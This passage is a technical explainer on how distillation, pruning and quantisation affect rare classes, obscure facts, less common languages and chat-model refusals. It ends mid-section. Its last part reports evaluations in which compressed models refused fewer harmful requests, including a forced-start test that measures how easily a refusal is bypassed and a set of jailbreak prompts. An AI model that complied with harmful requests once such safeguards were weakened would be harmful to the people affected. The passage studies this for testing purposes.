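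Distillation raised average accuracy from 43.22% to 45.39% but lowered accuracy on the ten worst classes from 2.33% to 0.87%. (One of the paper's tables lists this 1.46-point loss as that of the single worst class, but that class scored 0% with or without distillation.) With 100 test images per class, the student went from about 23 correct answers in 1,000 to about 9. Even without a teacher, it missed nearly all of these images, so the shortage of examples did much more harm than distillation.

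To find the cause, the team sorted the classes into ten buckets by the teacher's accuracy and calculated the teacher's average margin in each. The margin is the probability of the correct class minus that of the most likely wrong one, so in the wolf example it is 8% − 90%, or −82 points. The average margin was negative in five of the ten buckets, where the student was generally even less accurate than the teacher.

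Rarity alone doesn't predict how much distillation will harm accuracy on a class. On an imbalanced dataset with only ten classes, distillation raised accuracy on the worst class from 60.33% to 64.73%. On ImageNet, whose classes are similar in size, distilling a 34-layer network into an 18-layer one raised average accuracy by 0.15 points but lowered accuracy on the ten worst classes by 3.6 points.

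The remedy, called AdaAlpha, gives each class its own mixing weight:

α for a class = average of (teacher's probability for the correct class − its mean probability for each other class), or 0 if this is negative

The developer calculates this average on images held out from the teacher's training. With 100 classes, the teacher gets a mixing weight of about 0.80 on a class where it gives the correct answer an average probability of 80%. On a class where that average is 8%, its weight is about 0.07, so the student learns that class almost entirely from the labels.

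On CIFAR-100-LT, AdaAlpha raised average accuracy to 48.57% and accuracy on the ten worst classes to 4.20%. Both figures were higher than with standard distillation or without a teacher. AdaAlpha didn't help on a skewed version of ImageNet, where accuracy on the 100 worst classes was 1.39% without a teacher, 1.10% with standard distillation and 1.08% with AdaAlpha. A second method, which required the student to separate hard classes from easy ones by a wider margin, failed to train on either dataset. Lukasik and colleagues suspect that a couple of held-out images per class were too few to set the margins.

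### Training for the worst class

Robust distillation tries to make the largest class loss as small as possible. Wang, Narasimhan and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Distillation for Worst-class Performance*, do this by repeatedly shifting weight towards the classes on which the student does badly:

1. Start with a weight for each class, such as equal weights that add up to 1.
2. Measure the student's average loss on each class, using validation images outside the training set.
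3. Multiply each weight by e^(γ × loss), where γ sets the size of the step, and rescale the weights so that they add up to 1 again.
4. Train the student for a few steps with the new weights, then go back to step 2.

Suppose two classes each have a weight of 0.5, their losses are 0.2 and 2.0, and γ is 0.5. After one update their weights are 0.29 and 0.71.

Multiplying each class's loss by its weight may achieve little, because a large network can fit every training image and bring all the losses close to zero. The researchers therefore turn the weights into margins. They divide each class's weight by its share of the data. If the result is ten times as high for wolves as for coyotes, the student has to put the wolf score an extra ln 10, or about 2.3, ahead of the coyote score on pictures of wolves.

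A developer can use this robust objective for the teacher, the student or both. The team compared it with a standard objective and a balanced one, which counts every class equally. The table shows results on skewed datasets with 10 and 100 classes, again with teachers and students of the same size. The robust students in the table used correct labels for the validation images.

| Teacher | Student | Worst class (10 classes) | Balanced accuracy (10 classes) | Worst class (100 classes) | Balanced accuracy (100 classes) |
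|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Standard | 57.26% | 76.27% | 0.00% | 43.33% |
| None | Robust | 74.80% | 80.29% | 10.33% | 44.27% |
| Standard | Standard | 36.67% | 69.50% | 0.00% | 43.86% |
| Standard | Balanced | 71.23% | 80.50% | 4.39% | 50.40% |
| Robust | Standard | 71.15% | 80.95% | 7.32% | 47.93% |
| Standard | Robust | 73.59% | 77.92% | 12.28% | 30.79% |
| Balanced | Robust | 75.43% | 79.02% | 11.94% | 29.80% |
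| Robust | Robust | 74.70% | 77.99% | 13.18% | 31.88% |

With ten classes, robust training greatly improved accuracy on the worst class with little or no loss of average accuracy. With 100 classes, robust training of both teacher and student gave the highest worst-class accuracy, 13.18%. But a robust network trained without a teacher reached 10.33%, and its balanced accuracy was 12 points higher. A gain of under three points on the worst class isn't worth that loss unless the class is a high-cost one, and the algorithm has no information about costs, so it doesn't favour high-cost classes. A robust teacher with a standard student was a better compromise.

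A teacher that does well on its own worst class doesn't necessarily produce a student that does. In a test with ten classes where the teacher also labelled the validation images, a robust teacher did better on its worst class than a balanced teacher did. But the robust student trained from the robust teacher scored 69.21% on its worst class, compared with 75.56% for the one trained from the balanced teacher.

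Standard distillation did much more harm here than in *Teacher's pet*, lowering accuracy on the worst of ten classes from 57.26% to 36.67%. This is probably in part because Wang and colleagues trained the student only on the teacher's answers, equivalent to setting α to 1. Other settings differed too, but the contrast is a good reason to keep the correct labels in the loss.

The results also depend on a large validation set. The team made it from half of the original test images, which gave about 50 images per class in the 100-class collection, even though the rarest class had only 5 training images. Most developers who had 50 more images of a rare class would use them for training.

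Vilouras and colleagues apply the same kind of weight update to groups other than classes, such as patients scanned on a rare type of machine. They trained networks to distinguish diseased heart muscle from healthy hearts, using only two patients per class from the scanner being tested. Accuracy on that scanner was 62.8% with group weights and 55.8% with standard distillation. On a second scanner, it was 66.5% with group weights and 64.2% with standard distillation.

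The first of those tests had six patients and the second had 16. Each patient in the first test accounts for about 17 percentage points, so a seven-point difference is no real evidence of a benefit. The student also had 121 layers and the teacher 18, which is an odd choice for a test of compression. A larger test on bird photographs, which distilled a 50-layer network into an 18-layer one, is more informative. Group weights raised accuracy on the worst group from 78.0% to 81.7%, while average accuracy fell from 95.2% to 86.6%.

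### Correcting the scores with logit adjustment

Logit adjustment is cheaper, because it can improve a finished student without retraining. A logit is a network's raw score for a class, before conversion to a probability. These scores reflect both how well the input fits a class and how common the class was in training. Menon, Jayasumana and colleagues (2020), in *Long-Tail Learning via Logit Adjustment*, remove the second influence:

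adjusted score = score − ln(class's share of the training data)

For two classes with shares of 99% and 1%, this raises the rare class's score relative to the frequent one's by ln 99, or about 4.6. A rare-class score that was 3 below the frequent-class score ends up 1.6 above it, so the label changes to the rare class.

The method aims for the best balanced accuracy. On iNaturalist, a large collection of plant and animal photographs, it cut the balanced error (the average error rate over classes) from 38.66% to 33.98%. Building the correction into the training loss instead did slightly better, at 33.64%. Developers should use only one version, since using both would apply the correction twice.

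Combining logit adjustment with other remedies can overcorrect in the same way. *How Re-sampling Helps for Long-Tail Learning?* (2023) combined it with sampling every class equally often during training. Accuracy on the rarest classes of CIFAR-100-LT rose from 26.1% to 31.4%, but accuracy on the most frequent classes fell from 62.4% to 48.7%, and overall accuracy also fell.

Logit adjustment increases false alarms because it leaves out how common each class is. If the original scores are accurate, an input whose rare-class score is 3 below the other class's score has a 4.7% chance of being rare. Labelling all such inputs as rare produces about 20 false alarms for every true case. That may be right when screening for tumours, but it would make a wildlife survey useless.

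### Setting the correction from costs

A better correction uses the costs of the two errors. Labelling an input as rare is worthwhile if the chance that it is rare times the cost of a miss exceeds the chance that it isn't times the cost of a false alarm. In terms of scores, the developer should add this amount to the rare class:

correction = ln(cost of a miss ÷ cost of a false alarm)

If a miss costs 10 times as much as a false alarm, the correction is 2.3. The rare-class score in the example is still 0.7 below the other, so the label doesn't change. If a miss costs 100 times as much, the correction is 4.6 and the label changes to the rare class.

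This formula assumes the classes are as common in use as in training. If not, the developer should also add the logarithm of the ratio of the rare class's odds in use to its odds in training. Suppose half the training images belonged to the rare class but only 1% of inputs in use do. That adds −4.6, which cancels the correction for a cost ratio of 100, so the scores need no adjustment. With more than two classes, the developer can calculate the expected cost of each possible label and choose the label with the lowest.

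The probabilities also have to be accurate, and Menon and colleagues note that neural networks' probabilities often aren't. A developer can correct them first, or try several corrections on held-out data and keep the one with the lowest total cost. With only a handful of rare examples, though, the result on a single one can decide which correction looks best.

Sometimes no fixed correction works. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Logit Adjustment*, give the example of a classifier trained on far more cats than leopards. For a picture of a distant leopard, it gives "leopard" 30% and "cat" 70%, so the leopard score needs a boost of at least 0.85. For a picture of a cat, it gives "cat" 67% and "leopard" 33%, so any boost above 0.71 would make it label the cat a leopard. Their method adds a second correction that depends on the input and on which other classes are close rivals.

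### Rare classes with very few examples

Kim (2025), in *Distilling Balanced Knowledge from a Biased Teacher*, tested a newer remedy on students that were much smaller than their teachers. It starts by dividing the classes into a frequent, a middle and a rare third. The KL part of the loss then splits exactly into two pieces:

KL = difference in how the networks divide probability among the thirds + Σ (teacher's probability for the third × difference within that third)

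If the teacher gives the rare third a total probability of 5%, telling the rare classes apart gets only 5% of the weight in the second piece. Kim weights all three thirds equally in that piece, and in the first piece rescales the teacher's answers so that each third gets about the same total probability over a batch of images.

The table shows accuracy on the rare third of classes when a 32-layer network was distilled into an 8-layer one. "Imbalance" is the size of the largest class divided by the size of the smallest. The image counts are calculated from the largest class, which has 500 images.

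| Collection | Imbalance | Training images per rare class | No teacher | Best earlier method | Kim's method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TinyImageNet-LT | 10 | about 50–110 | 29.72% | 34.81% | 40.66% |
| TinyImageNet-LT | 20 | about 25–70 | 21.46% | 26.58% | 31.33% |
| TinyImageNet-LT | 100 | about 5–25 | 4.73% | 9.09% | 10.48% |
| CIFAR-100-LT | 100 | about 5–25 | 13.38% | 15.09% | 27.21% |

On the 200-class TinyImageNet-LT, the gain over earlier methods shrank from nearly six points to 1.4 as the number of images per rare class fell. The gain on CIFAR-100-LT was 12 points with equally few images, so the difficulty of the classes matters as well as their size. On TinyImageNet-LT, standard distillation raised overall accuracy, but accuracy on the rare third of classes was lower than with no teacher at every level of imbalance (3.38% against 4.73% at the highest).

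The earlier methods in this comparison were all designed for balanced data. Applying logit adjustment to an ordinary student might therefore achieve some of Kim's gain with much less effort. *Balancing Knowledge Distillation for Imbalance Learning with Bilevel Optimization* (2026) describes other options, such as training several teachers on less skewed parts of the data and distilling them into one student.

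Changing the loss also works without a teacher. In *Rethinking Class Imbalance for Single-Cell Foundation Models*, Dong and Zhong (2026) fine-tuned three large networks to identify cell types from gene activity and compared six losses in 162 training runs. They counted a cell type as rare if it made up less than 5% of the training data. Logit adjustment raised average recall on rare types by about 5.6 points but had the lowest precision of the six losses. A class-balanced loss, which gives errors on small classes more weight, raised recall by 5.4 points and precision by 3.1.

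Among rare types that the networks could learn at all, those with the fewest training cells gained most from changing the loss function. The reported gains are probably too large, because the researchers picked the best of six loss functions for each type after seeing the test results. The best of six noisy scores tends to be too high, especially for small classes. Four of the 23 rare types had an F1 score below 0.2 with every loss function.

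All these remedies need some rare examples. Logit adjustment can calculate its correction from class sizes alone, but it assumes that a class looks the same in training and in use. *Long-Tail Learning with Foundation Model* (2023) points out that this assumption is doubtful when a class has little data, since five photographs of wolves can't show what most wolves look like. Wang, Chen and colleagues learn their corrections from held-out examples, and for very small classes they pull each correction towards the average for classes of similar frequency. This makes the estimates more stable but can't reveal what is unusual about a particular disease.

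The same team also tested Qwen3.5 language models with 0.8 and 2 billion weights on sorting texts and diagnosing rare diseases. The correction that depends on rival classes helped most on three of the four text tasks and on the diagnoses. On the fourth text task, recognising emotions, a fixed correction for each class was nearly as good. The models were fine-tuned classifiers with a set list of labels, and none of the studies here tests the remedies on a distilled chat model.

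Logit adjustment wouldn't transfer directly to a chat model, because the model's scores are for the next piece of text and a rare kind of request has no score of its own to raise. Developers can still check the teacher's answers to rare requests, then give those requests more weight or more examples during distillation.

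## Checking facts and skills in a compressed language model

A language model that answers any question has no list of classes to check one by one, so testers have to choose which facts, skills and languages to measure. A compressed model can do well on those and still do badly on everything else.

Results from image classifiers suggest that compressing a language model should damage its knowledge of rare facts first. A broad test found something closer to the opposite, although how it measured losses may partly explain the result.

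### Popular and obscure facts

Wu, Semenova and colleagues (2026), in *The Asymmetric Harms of LLM Compression*, compressed three models with 8 to 9 billion weights (Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen-3-8B and Gemma-2-9B), using 11 methods of quantisation and pruning at several strengths. They then asked each version two sets of questions, without giving it any documents to consult:

- PopQA has about 14,000 questions built from Wikidata, a public database of facts. The team ranked them by how often people view the Wikipedia page of the question's subject, and split them into equal thirds.
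- Head-to-Tail has 18,171 questions about films, books, academic work and general topics, in three groups based on signals such as page traffic and ratings.

Compressed models were generally still most accurate on facts about the most popular subjects ("frequent facts" below). On PopQA, the original models scored about 30 percentage points higher on these facts than on the other two groups. Ranking the groups by retention (the compressed model's score divided by the original's) reversed the order. The table counts how often this happened among the 105 compressed versions.

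| Result | PopQA | Head-to-Tail |
|---|---|---|
| Rare facts had higher retention than the whole dataset | 104 | 93 |
| Frequent facts had lower retention than the whole dataset | 92 | 49 |
| Rare facts had higher retention than frequent facts | 104 | 82 |
| The model lost a larger share of its correct answers on frequent facts than on rare ones | 93 | 48 |

The pattern holds in almost every case on PopQA but is much weaker on Head-to-Tail. The 105 tests are also not independent, because they come from three models and include versions compressed so heavily that they barely work.

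The size of the difference depends on the compression method. With three common types of 4-bit quantisation, every group's retention on PopQA was within 5.3 points of the overall figure. When the team removed half of the weights, retention of rare facts was 16.5 to 28.4 points above the overall figure, and retention of frequent ones was 1.3 to 13.8 points below it. Removing 10% to 15% of the layers with the ShortGPT method produced the widest gaps between the two groups, 42 to 53 points.

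### Are the surviving rare facts just easy guesses?

Wu and colleagues gave every version of a model the same questions and divided each score by the original model's score, which accounts for models' lower accuracy on obscure subjects. But they didn't test whether the original model's correct answers were due to chance, or compare questions of the same type across the popularity groups.

Guessing could produce this pattern by itself. A model that has never come across a village may still guess its country from the spelling of its name, and a compressed version can probably make the same guess. The original Llama answered 26% of PopQA questions correctly, which implies roughly 46% for frequent facts and 16% for rare ones. Suppose that 10 points of each score come from guesses that survive compression, and that compression wipes out half of the facts the model really remembers:

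- frequent facts: 10 + 36 = 46% before, 10 + 18 = 28% after, a retention of 61%
- rare facts: 10 + 6 = 16% before, 10 + 3 = 13% after, a retention of 81%

Rare facts appear to do 20 points better, although the model has forgotten half of what it knew in both groups.

A low starting score also inflates retention because compression makes some wrong answers right by luck, and the original model had more wrong answers about rare facts. If 2% of wrong answers become right, the gain equals about 10% of the original score for rare facts but only 2% for frequent ones.

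The last row of the table avoids this second problem because it counts only answers that the original model got right. The pattern mostly holds on PopQA but disappears on Head-to-Tail, where frequent facts had the larger loss in 48 of 105 versions. Lucky new answers may therefore account for much of the apparent advantage of rare facts on Head-to-Tail.

A low starting score can't fully explain why the model lost a smaller share of its correct answers about rare facts. The middle third of PopQA started about as low as the rare third, but when ShortGPT removed 5% of Llama's layers, the model lost 19.1% of its correct answers in the rare third and 38% to 40% in each of the other groups. The rare questions may include more types that are easy to guess, since PopQA mixes 16 types of question.

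Testers could settle this by comparing groups within one type of question and subtracting the score of a simple guesser, such as a program that always gives the most common answer for that type. Until someone does, the study is good evidence against assuming that compression always removes rare facts first, but weak evidence that it preserves them. The compressed models still got most rare facts wrong, because the original models already did.

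### Confidence in newly wrong answers

Even mild compression changed many answers. Llama lost 22.3% of its correct PopQA answers after 4-bit quantisation with the common GPTQ method, and 35.0% after ShortGPT removed 5% of its layers.

An operator would get little warning of these mistakes from the model's confidence. The researchers calculated confidence from the probability the model gave to each piece of its answer, then rescaled it using a fifth of the questions so that it matched how often such answers were right. On the answers that 4-bit GPTQ had turned from right to wrong, Llama's median confidence was 0.50 for rare facts and 0.60 for frequent ones. The original model was right only 26% of the time, so these new mistakes looked about twice as trustworthy as a typical answer.

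A rule that rechecks every answer with a confidence below 0.5 would therefore miss about half of the newly wrong answers about rare facts, and more than half of those about frequent facts. Confidence fell to about 0.03 with 2-bit GPTQ, but accuracy had dropped to 1% by then, so the warning would have come too late.

Median confidence was higher for frequent facts than for rare ones in 55 of the 105 versions on PopQA, about as many as expected by chance, and in 78 on Head-to-Tail.

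The same study found that average bias scores can hide large changes. With one 3-bit version of Llama, the preference for stereotyped answers rose by about 6 points in sentences with male pronouns and fell by about 4 in those with female pronouns, leaving the average almost unchanged. The largest change for a single occupation, a fall of 53 points for secretaries, is much less certain, because its 95% interval runs from 14 to 78 points and the researchers chose it as the most extreme of many results.

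### Skills that disappear when layers are removed

Skills can decline much more abruptly than factual knowledge. In *What Breaks and What Comes Back*, Dhoka, Pandhare and colleagues (2026) removed whole layers from four models with 1.2 to 1.7 billion weights. They chose the layers that least changed the signal passing through them, and removed 2 of 16 each from Llama-3.2-1B and OLMo-2-1B, 4 of 24 from SmolLM2-1.7B and 7 of 28 from Qwen2.5-1.5B.

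The researchers then retrained the pruned models on six kinds of example, including maths problems and harmful requests, for which the original model wrote the answers. The table shows the range of retention across the four models. A token is a word or part of a word.

| Skill | After pruning | After retraining on 1 million tokens | After retraining on 4.48 million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Function calling | 0–5% | 54–97% | 62–98% |
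| Maths | 0–7% | 15–38% | 29–58% |
| Structured output | 4–49% | 73–149% | 75–133% |
| Following instructions | 20–66% | 58–71% | 59–77% |
| General knowledge | 57–87% | 67–115% | 67–115% |

Maths and function calling, which AI agents use to operate their tools, collapsed in all four models. Retention of general knowledge was between −5% and 68% after correction for guessing on the test, which was multiple choice with four options. Before that correction, general knowledge seemed to have survived pruning.

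The collapse was partly due to formatting errors. A computer could read only 6% of the pruned Llama's function calls and none of Qwen's, so a score of zero doesn't show that a model could no longer choose the right tool. Function calling may have recovered so much better than maths because a format is probably easier to relearn than a way of reasoning. Some scores for structured output went above 100% because retraining taught the model a format that the original had handled badly.

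Recovery could be worse in real use than in these tests, because the retraining examples closely resembled the test questions. The maths problems used for retraining came from the training half of the same collection as the test problems. Each test had only 150 to 300 questions, so a single retention figure could easily be off by 10 points.

Longer retraining helped maths most but could weaken other skills. In SmolLM2, maths retention rose from 15% to 34% while function calling fell from 93% to 77%. In three of the four models, retraining only the last three layers left average retention 5 to 18 points lower than adding small trainable grids of weights to every layer. Using 21 short trial runs to plan the best mix of examples worked no better than using the same number of tokens for longer retraining with an equal mix.

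The pruned models also refused fewer harmful requests. The researchers gave each model 100 harmful requests and 100 harmless ones. The original models refused 66% to 97% of the harmful requests, and the pruned ones refused 29% to 51%. The researchers counted refusals by looking for typical phrases and did not judge whether the other answers were harmful. Some of the pruned models' answers may have been too garbled to help anyone.

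Retraining restored refusals only if the training examples included refusals. The original Qwen model refused 97% of harmful requests, but it also wrongly refused 51% of harmless ones. The planning method used no safety examples, and after retraining, Qwen refused 50% of harmful requests and 6% of harmless ones.

The retrained model refused 50% of harmful requests, down from 97% for the original, and answered 94% of harmless ones, up from 49%. The study's safety score is the average of these two rates, so it barely changed, going from 73% to 72%. Testers should report the two rates separately.

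### How sample text decides what a model keeps

Many methods for compressing language models also use calibration data, a small sample of text used to help decide which weights matter. Because developers often use whatever text comes with the software, they may be unknowingly choosing which inputs count as frequent for the model.

Wanda, a common pruning method, multiplies the size of each weight by the typical strength of the signal reaching it on a sample of text, and removes the weights with the lowest scores. Suppose one weight is 0.8 and its signal averages 0.1, while another is 0.2 with a signal of 1.0. Their scores are 0.08 and 0.2, so Wanda removes the first. If the first weight's signal rises to 2.0 on questions about drug doses, a sample of those questions would have given it a score of 1.6, and Wanda would have kept it.

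A random sample often has only 128 passages, so it has an 88% chance of missing a kind of text that appears in one passage in 1,000.

He, Yin and colleagues (*Preserving LLM Capabilities through Calibration Data Curation*, 2025) varied the subject of the calibration sample and also tested the compressed models on other subjects. The table shows scores for an 8-billion-weight Llama 3 model after 4-bit quantisation with GPTQ.

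| Calibration data | Common sense | Maths | Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encyclopedia articles | 65.23% | 31.22% | 34.83% |
| Common-sense questions | 68.75% | 28.36% | 31.42% |
| Maths questions | 63.21% | 36.92% | 32.18% |
| Code questions | 62.84% | 29.75% | 39.26% |

Compared with the encyclopedia sample, each specialised sample gave better results on its own subject and worse results on the other two. This happened in all eight combinations of two models and four compression methods. In the table, the maths and code samples gained more on their own subject than they lost on the other two combined, so their average over the three subjects would be better than the encyclopedia sample's.

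These scores can be unstable. For one model in the same study, increasing the sample from 16 passages to 128 cut the code score from 57.67% to 34.03%, a larger change than any from switching subjects.

Researchers disagree about how much the subject of the calibration data matters. *A Free Lunch in LLM Compression* (2025) reports that a pruned model scored 60% higher on coding when calibrated with code instead of general web text. *Frequency Matters* (2026) found little or no correlation between the subject of the calibration data and performance on that subject, and reports higher scores on a Spanish knowledge test after calibration with Chinese text than with Spanish text.

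A developer can't predict from this which sample will work best. As with image classifiers, it makes sense to add examples of every high-cost kind of input to a varied general sample. Developers can then compress the model with several random draws and compare the results on separate test questions, which should include subjects missing from the sample.

### Removing experts for one subject

The choice of calibration data matters even more in a mixture-of-experts model. Each layer contains many small networks, called experts, and a router sends each token to only a few of them. The model needs memory for all its experts, so developers save space by deleting those that the router seldom uses on that data.

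If the sample used to score the experts leaves out a kind of input, the experts that handle that input look useless. *Modality-Aware Expert Pruning for MoE-Based Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) describes this in models that answer questions about images. The sample consisted mostly of conversations about natural photographs, so experts that specialised in charts got low scores. After the researchers removed half of the experts, the models did badly on questions about charts. The researchers concluded that adding examples from the intended use to the sample can fix such a gap without a substantial loss elsewhere.

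*Domain-Specific Pruning of Large Mixture-of-Experts Models with Few-shot Demonstrations* (2025) tested how specialised the experts are. The researchers listed the 128 highest-ranked experts for each subject, then removed those that appeared on only one subject's list. The table shows the change in score in percentage points.

| Experts removed | Maths test | Science test | Coding test |
|---|---|---|---|
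| Maths only | −9.75 | −1.72 | +1.95 |
| Code only | +1.59 | +0.81 | −6.64 |
| Science only | +2.25 | −11.82 | −2.25 |

The model got worse mostly in the subject whose experts were missing. This suits a developer who wants a maths model, but it also means that tests in maths and code would barely reveal the loss of the science experts.

A specialised model can still perform well in its own subject after many more experts are removed. In *OMP-MoE* (2026), a model that kept half of its experts, chosen using maths text, scored 89.8% on a maths test, compared with 89.1% for the full model. When the experts were chosen using code instead, the coding score fell from 93.3% to 89.6%. Each score covers only the subject used to choose the experts, so these results don't measure what the model lost in other subjects.

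General text is a safer choice of calibration data for a general model, but it doesn't guarantee good results. *Towards Robust Calibration Dataset for Domain-General Mixture of Experts Pruning* (2026) compared web text with maths text. The model pruned using web text scored higher on a broad knowledge test (61.7% against 58.5%) and slightly lower on maths (38.9% against 40.8%). Strangely, both pruned versions beat the unpruned model on both tests, so these small differences may reflect something other than which experts the researchers kept.

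Two samples of general text can also produce very different models. *What We Keep of What We Forget* (2026) removed half of a model's experts twice, using a different collection of general text each time to choose them. The two sets of removed experts were 86.2% the same, but one model scored 40.98% on a four-option knowledge test and the other 22.95%, no better than guessing. The experts removed from only one of the models were apparently essential.

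### Less common languages

Languages are a good test of what compression does to rare inputs, because most models learn from far more English than Bengali or Zulu. *The Uneven Impact of Post-Training Quantization in Machine Translation* (Marie and Fujita, 2025) reports tests of five quantised models translating between English and 55 other languages, scored with COMET, an automatic measure of translation quality. The table gives the results for translation into English by an 8-billion-weight Llama 3.1 model, quantised with two tools, bitsandbytes and GGUF.

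| From | Original | 4-bit (bitsandbytes) | 4-bit (GGUF) | 2-bit (GGUF) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| French | 81.6 | 81.3 | 81.7 | 79.9 |
| Japanese | 79.3 | 77.8 | 78.5 | 76.3 |
| Bengali | 72.2 | 64.5 | 68.0 | 70.2 |
| Malayalam | 71.8 | 62.1 | 68.8 | 68.1 |
| Zulu | 58.4 | 56.3 | 57.8 | 47.6 |

At 4-bit precision, COMET scores hardly changed for French but fell sharply for Bengali and Malayalam. The bitsandbytes method uses no calibration data, so a calibration sample biased towards English can't explain those losses. However, COMET points aren't directly comparable across languages, and each score comes from a single run.

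Using fewer bits didn't always do more harm. With GGUF, Bengali translations were worse at 4 bits than at 2. The difference was clearer on a second measure, which compares the characters of each translation with those of a human one. That score fell from 32.6 to 18.7 at 4 bits but was 34.3 at 2 bits. Testers would not have predicted this from the bit count or the French scores, so they need to check each language in each version.

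Larger models usually coped better with compression. At 4 bits, Qwen3-32B lost at most half a point on translation into English from any of the six languages for which the paper reports scores. But Llama-3.3-70B, more than twice that size, lost 6.2 points on Zulu when compressed with bitsandbytes.

*The Multilingual Quantization Tax* (Soualhi, 2026) reports similarly uneven losses in newer small models, again with a 4-bit method that needs no calibration data. On a ten-option knowledge test, one Gemma 4 model lost 4.3 points in English, 3.9 in Hindi and 11.4 in Arabic. A Qwen 3.5 model of similar size lost only 2.7 points in Arabic but 7.0 in Swahili. The losses in one model are therefore a poor guide to those in another. Some of the study's other comparisons mean little because the uncompressed model already scored no better than guessing.

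*English K_Quantization of LLMs Does Not Disproportionately Diminish Multilingual Performance* (2025) reaches the opposite conclusion. The choice of method may explain some of the disagreement. Marie and Fujita used K-quantisation with GGUF, and it generally did the least damage of the four methods they compared.

Changing the language of the calibration data seems to help only a little at 4 bits. In *Calibrating Beyond English*, Chimoto, Elhoushi and Bassett (2026) calibrated a Llama model with different languages and averaged its scores on a knowledge test in several languages. English calibration text gave 48.90% and a mixture of 112 languages gave 50.45%. The difference is about one standard error, so it could easily be chance. Swahili text alone gave 44.30%, so calibrating with a single less common language may lower the score more than a mixture raises it.

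At 2 bits, Marie and Fujita found a clearer benefit. Calibrating with Bengali instead of English raised the score for translation from English into Bengali from 44.9 to 48.0, still far below the original model's 75.6. For translation from Bengali into English, the change is listed as a gain of 0.8 points in the paper's text but a loss of 0.8 points in its table.

Quantisation can also stop a model from producing some tokens, or pieces of text. *Estimating Silenced Tokens in Quantized LLMs* (2026) found that one Qwen model lost 27% of its Korean tokens, 23% of its Thai tokens and only 0.3% of its Latin-alphabet tokens. These figures combine losses from every quantisation setting in the study, so any one version would lose no more than that and probably less. A multiple-choice test can miss this damage because the model only has to name an option, so testers should also ask it to write in each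 language its users speak.

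## Checking refusals after compression or fine-tuning

Developers train chat models to refuse harmful requests, such as those for help with a violent crime. Most chat models probably receive few of these requests, but answering one can do far more harm than an ordinary mistake, so harmful requests are rare, high-cost inputs.

Ordinary quality tests hardly measure how a model handles harmful requests. If one request in 1,000 is harmful, a drop in the refusal rate (the share of harmful requests that the model declines) from 90% to 60% lowers average accuracy by only 0.03 percentage points. Many quality tests contain no harmful requests, so the same drop wouldn't affect their scores.

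The refusal rate means little without the over-refusal rate, the share of harmless requests that the model declines, because a model that refuses everything has a perfect refusal rate. *Pruning Unsafe Tickets* (Si, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of a safety method called circuit breaking on a Mistral model with 7 billion weights. The method removed every unsafe answer, but the model also refused every harmless request in the test.

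Small rises in over-refusal matter too, because harmless requests are much more common. If one request in 1,000 is harmful, a model whose refusal rate rises by 10 percentage points on harmful requests and 1 point on harmless ones wrongly refuses about 100 more harmless requests for each additional harmful request it refuses.

### Three small models at 4 bits

Kaya (2026), in *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*, compared three chat models of 3 to 4 billion weights with their compressed copies. The main copies used a common 4-bit method. Kaya ran two tests:

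- In the forced-start test, the model received 562 harmful requests and had to continue a reply whose first eight tokens already agreed to help. This measures how easily someone can bypass a refusal.
- In the free-start test, the model received 400 prompts that try to talk it into a harmful answer (jailbreaks) and wrote the whole reply itself.

An AI judge then decided whether each reply did what the prompt asked. The table shows how much more often the 4-bit copy complied than the original, in percentage points.

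| Test | Qwen2.5-3B | Llama-3.2-3B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forced start | +6.2 | 0.0 | −1.6 |
| Free start | −2.3 | −10.3 | +3.8 |

Only the 6.2-point rise and the 10.3-point fall were statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. The fall was in Llama's compliance with jailbreaks, from 45.0% before compression to 34.8% after it. The original complied with 54 prompts that the 4-bit copy did not, compared with 13 the other way round, a difference very unlikely to be due to chance (McNemar's test). A second automated judge also found a fall of 7.2 points, but nobody checked these replies by hand.

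Kaya had first run the free-start test on 200 other prompts, where 4-bit Qwen3-4B complied 10 points more often than the original model. On the 400 new prompts, the difference was only 3.8 points. Without the second set, Kaya would have reported an effect that may not exist.

For the forced-start test, Kaya labelled 800 replies in pairs without being told which model wrote each reply. In 101 pairs, the AI judge had given the two Qwen2.5 replies different labels. Kaya labelled only the 4-bit model's reply as harmful in 34 of these pairs and only the original model's reply as harmful in 9, which confirms the direction of the change.

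The size of the rise is much less certain. The estimate from Kaya's labels is 19.4 points, with a 95% interval from 6 to 33. The 101 pairs account for only 4.4 of those points. The rest comes from a handful of the 50 pairs that Kaya sampled from those where the judge gave both replies the same label. Kaya read 25 of the 393 pairs in which the judge found no harm, so each of those 25 can move the estimate by 2.8 points. The judge often missed replies that had begun to comply before the length limit cut them off.

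The 4-bit Llama complied with fewer jailbreaks, but it also refused more harmless requests written in the style of a jailbreak (15.2% compared with 9.5%). It refused plain harmless requests about as often as before. Kaya concludes that the model did not get better at recognising harm.

The extra refusals may still be worthwhile. If a service receives ten harmless jailbreak-style prompts for each harmful one, the 4-bit copy is better when a harmful answer is more than about 5.5 times as bad as a wrongful refusal. This threshold is rough, because the over-refusal result comes from only 210 prompts and Kaya did not correct it for multiple tests.

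### Why changed answers prove little

A developer might compare two models by counting the prompts that one refuses and the other complies with. Kaya tested how informative this count is by also making 8-bit copies, which predict ordinary text almost exactly as well as the originals.

In the forced-start test, the 8-bit copies of the three models got a different label from the originals on 9.6%, 10.1% and 3.0% of prompts. These changes went in both directions and largely cancelled out, so the overall rates of harmful replies moved by only 0.7 to 1.2 points, and every interval included zero.

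This happens because a model writes one token at a time, and each token affects those that follow. If "I can" and "I can't" are almost equally likely, a tiny change in the weights can turn a refusal into an answer on one prompt and do the reverse on another. In Kaya's check, running the same weights twice gave identical text, so the software wasn't adding differences.

More labels changed with the 4-bit copies, between 8.0% and 18.5%. For Llama, 104 of the 562 labels changed, 52 in each direction, so the rate of harmful replies stayed the same. Chat services usually choose tokens partly at random, which can also change the labels. When Kaya ran the original Llama twice in this way, the labels differed on 18.9% of prompts, compared with 19.4% between the original and the 4-bit copy.

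A change in the refusal rate is evidence that compression weakened a model's refusals if it is clearly larger than the change in an 8-bit copy. A few examples of the compressed model answering requests that the original refused are not evidence of this.

### Does the size of the rounding error matter, or its pattern?

Rounding changes every weight slightly. Perhaps any change of that size, not just rounding, makes Llama refuse more and Qwen2.5 refuse less. Kaya tested this by building models with artificial errors the same size as the rounding errors.

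Suppose rounding changes a weight from 0.83 to 0.80, an error of −0.03. The artificial versions treat it as follows:

- The mirror image reverses the error, so the weight becomes 0.86.
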